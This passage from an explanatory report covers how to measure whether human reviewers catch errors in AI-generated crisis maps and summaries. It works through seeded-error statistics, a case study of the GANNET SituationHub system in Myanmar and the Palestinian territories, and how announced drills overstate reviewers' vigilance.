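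A perfect score also doesn't show that an officer's true miss rate is zero. If that rate is p, her chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence. That rate is approximately 3/n, as for a repaired model's false alerts, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If she catches all 60 seeded errors, her true miss rate could therefore still be about 5%. If she misses three of the 60, it could be as high as 12%.

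The calculation is valid only if the seeded errors are a fair sample of the errors she will meet. If all sixty were wet car parks, the test would measure only how well she recognizes those. Pooling several officers' scores can also hide a weak officer. If six officers review ten errors each, one who misses a quarter of errors still has about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

Comparing two designs takes even more errors. If a new review screen raised the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%, the county would need about 170 seeded errors for each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Counties that use the same model could share the work.

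The director should decide before the tests what will happen if staff fail them. The Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Army still used it in war.

### Human review in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories

*Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes how people review the output of GANNET SituationHub in real crises. This system, from the organization Data Friendly Space, collects documents about a crisis and uses a language model to summarize them for aid workers. It produces written analyses instead of maps, but its reviewers face some of the same problems.

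After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the system took in media reports that turned out to be government propaganda. People had supposedly vetted every source before it entered the system, but these reports were written and formatted like ordinary crisis updates, and their content reached the system's analysis before anyone noticed. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit knew the country well enough to flag the propaganda during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff then excluded it from the analyses meant to inform aid decisions.

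In another case, the system cited a UNICEF appeal but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because it had stored and tagged the documents incorrectly. A reader who checked only that the UNICEF document existed would have missed the mistake.

In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system repeatedly merged Gaza and the West Bank into one analysis. This hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misrepresented what people in the West Bank needed. Editing one summary did not prevent the error from recurring in the next, so the team reconfigured the system to report on each governorate separately. Staff generally corrected isolated errors by hand before publication and referred recurring ones to the technical team.

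Seeded errors modelled on these cases would make a better test than random alterations. Testers could give a flood map the gauge record of a different river with a similar name, or average a flooded district with the dry one beside it. They could also include a false report that looks official, which an officer could detect only by phoning someone who knows the area.

The account doesn't show how well the reviewers performed. Mahanta and Johnson don't say how many analyses the reviewers checked, how many errors they missed or how long they took. The account also presents Data Friendly Space's own view of its system and, like nearly all such accounts, it can describe only the errors that someone eventually found.

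An agency can estimate how many errors its reviewers missed by having two of them check the same outputs independently. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all errors, there were about 30. Together the two found 25, so they missed about five. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to see, such as an output based on convincing propaganda, tend to be hard for the other as well.

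Controlled experiments provide error rates, and Skitka's experiment with students was in effect a seeded-error test. Trained duty officers might do better, but an agency can't assume that without testing them.

### Why announced drills overstate vigilance

Officers who know that today's maps contain errors will look for them. Suppose an officer checks the river gauge for one map in four on an ordinary night but for every map during a drill, and the gauge always reveals the error. The drill will measure a detection rate of 100%, when her normal rate is 25%.

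Seeded tests add to this effect because they contain so many errors. In the county's test, one map in ten is wrong, so an officer who finds a few errors will expect more. On ordinary nights, she may see hundreds of correct maps in a row, which makes a wrong one easier to miss.

Managers also tend to schedule drills for when enough staff are available and nothing else is happening. If they announce a shutdown drill a week ahead, staff have time to prepare, for example by finding a password they would need. Being watched can make some decisions worse, but a drill that removes surprise, fatigue and competing work will usually make people look more vigilant than they are.

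Announced drills still help teach procedures, and a bad result is informative. If officers miss 30% of errors while they are looking for them, they will probably miss more when they aren't.

Surprise drills are more realistic but can be dangerous, since one led to the false missile alert in Hawaii. A safer method is to tell staff that tests will happen during the season, but not when. The county can block test messages at its gateway to the phone companies and have the software replace a seeded map with the correct one as soon as the officer approves the seeded one. A supervisor who knows about the test has to be ready to end it if a real emergency begins, and the county should not use seeded maps during a flood.

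Officers may then assume that a real error is only another test. The county can reduce this risk by requiring the same response to every suspected error, including a call to the hydrologist. It should also keep individual scores out of personnel files, because officers who fear punishment for missing a seeded error can protect themselves by rejecting more maps, including correct ones.

Realistic tests produce results slowly. If officers review ten maps on each of 20 rainy nights a year and the county plants an error in one map in 50, they will see four planted errors a year, and collecting 60 will take 15 years. The county can instead use announced tests to get enough errors and a few surprise tests to see how far the scores drop. Suppose officers catch 54 of 60 errors when they expect them but only five of ten when they don't. The second sample is small but still informative, because officers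 who catch 90% of errors on average would catch five or fewer of ten only about once in 600 such tests.
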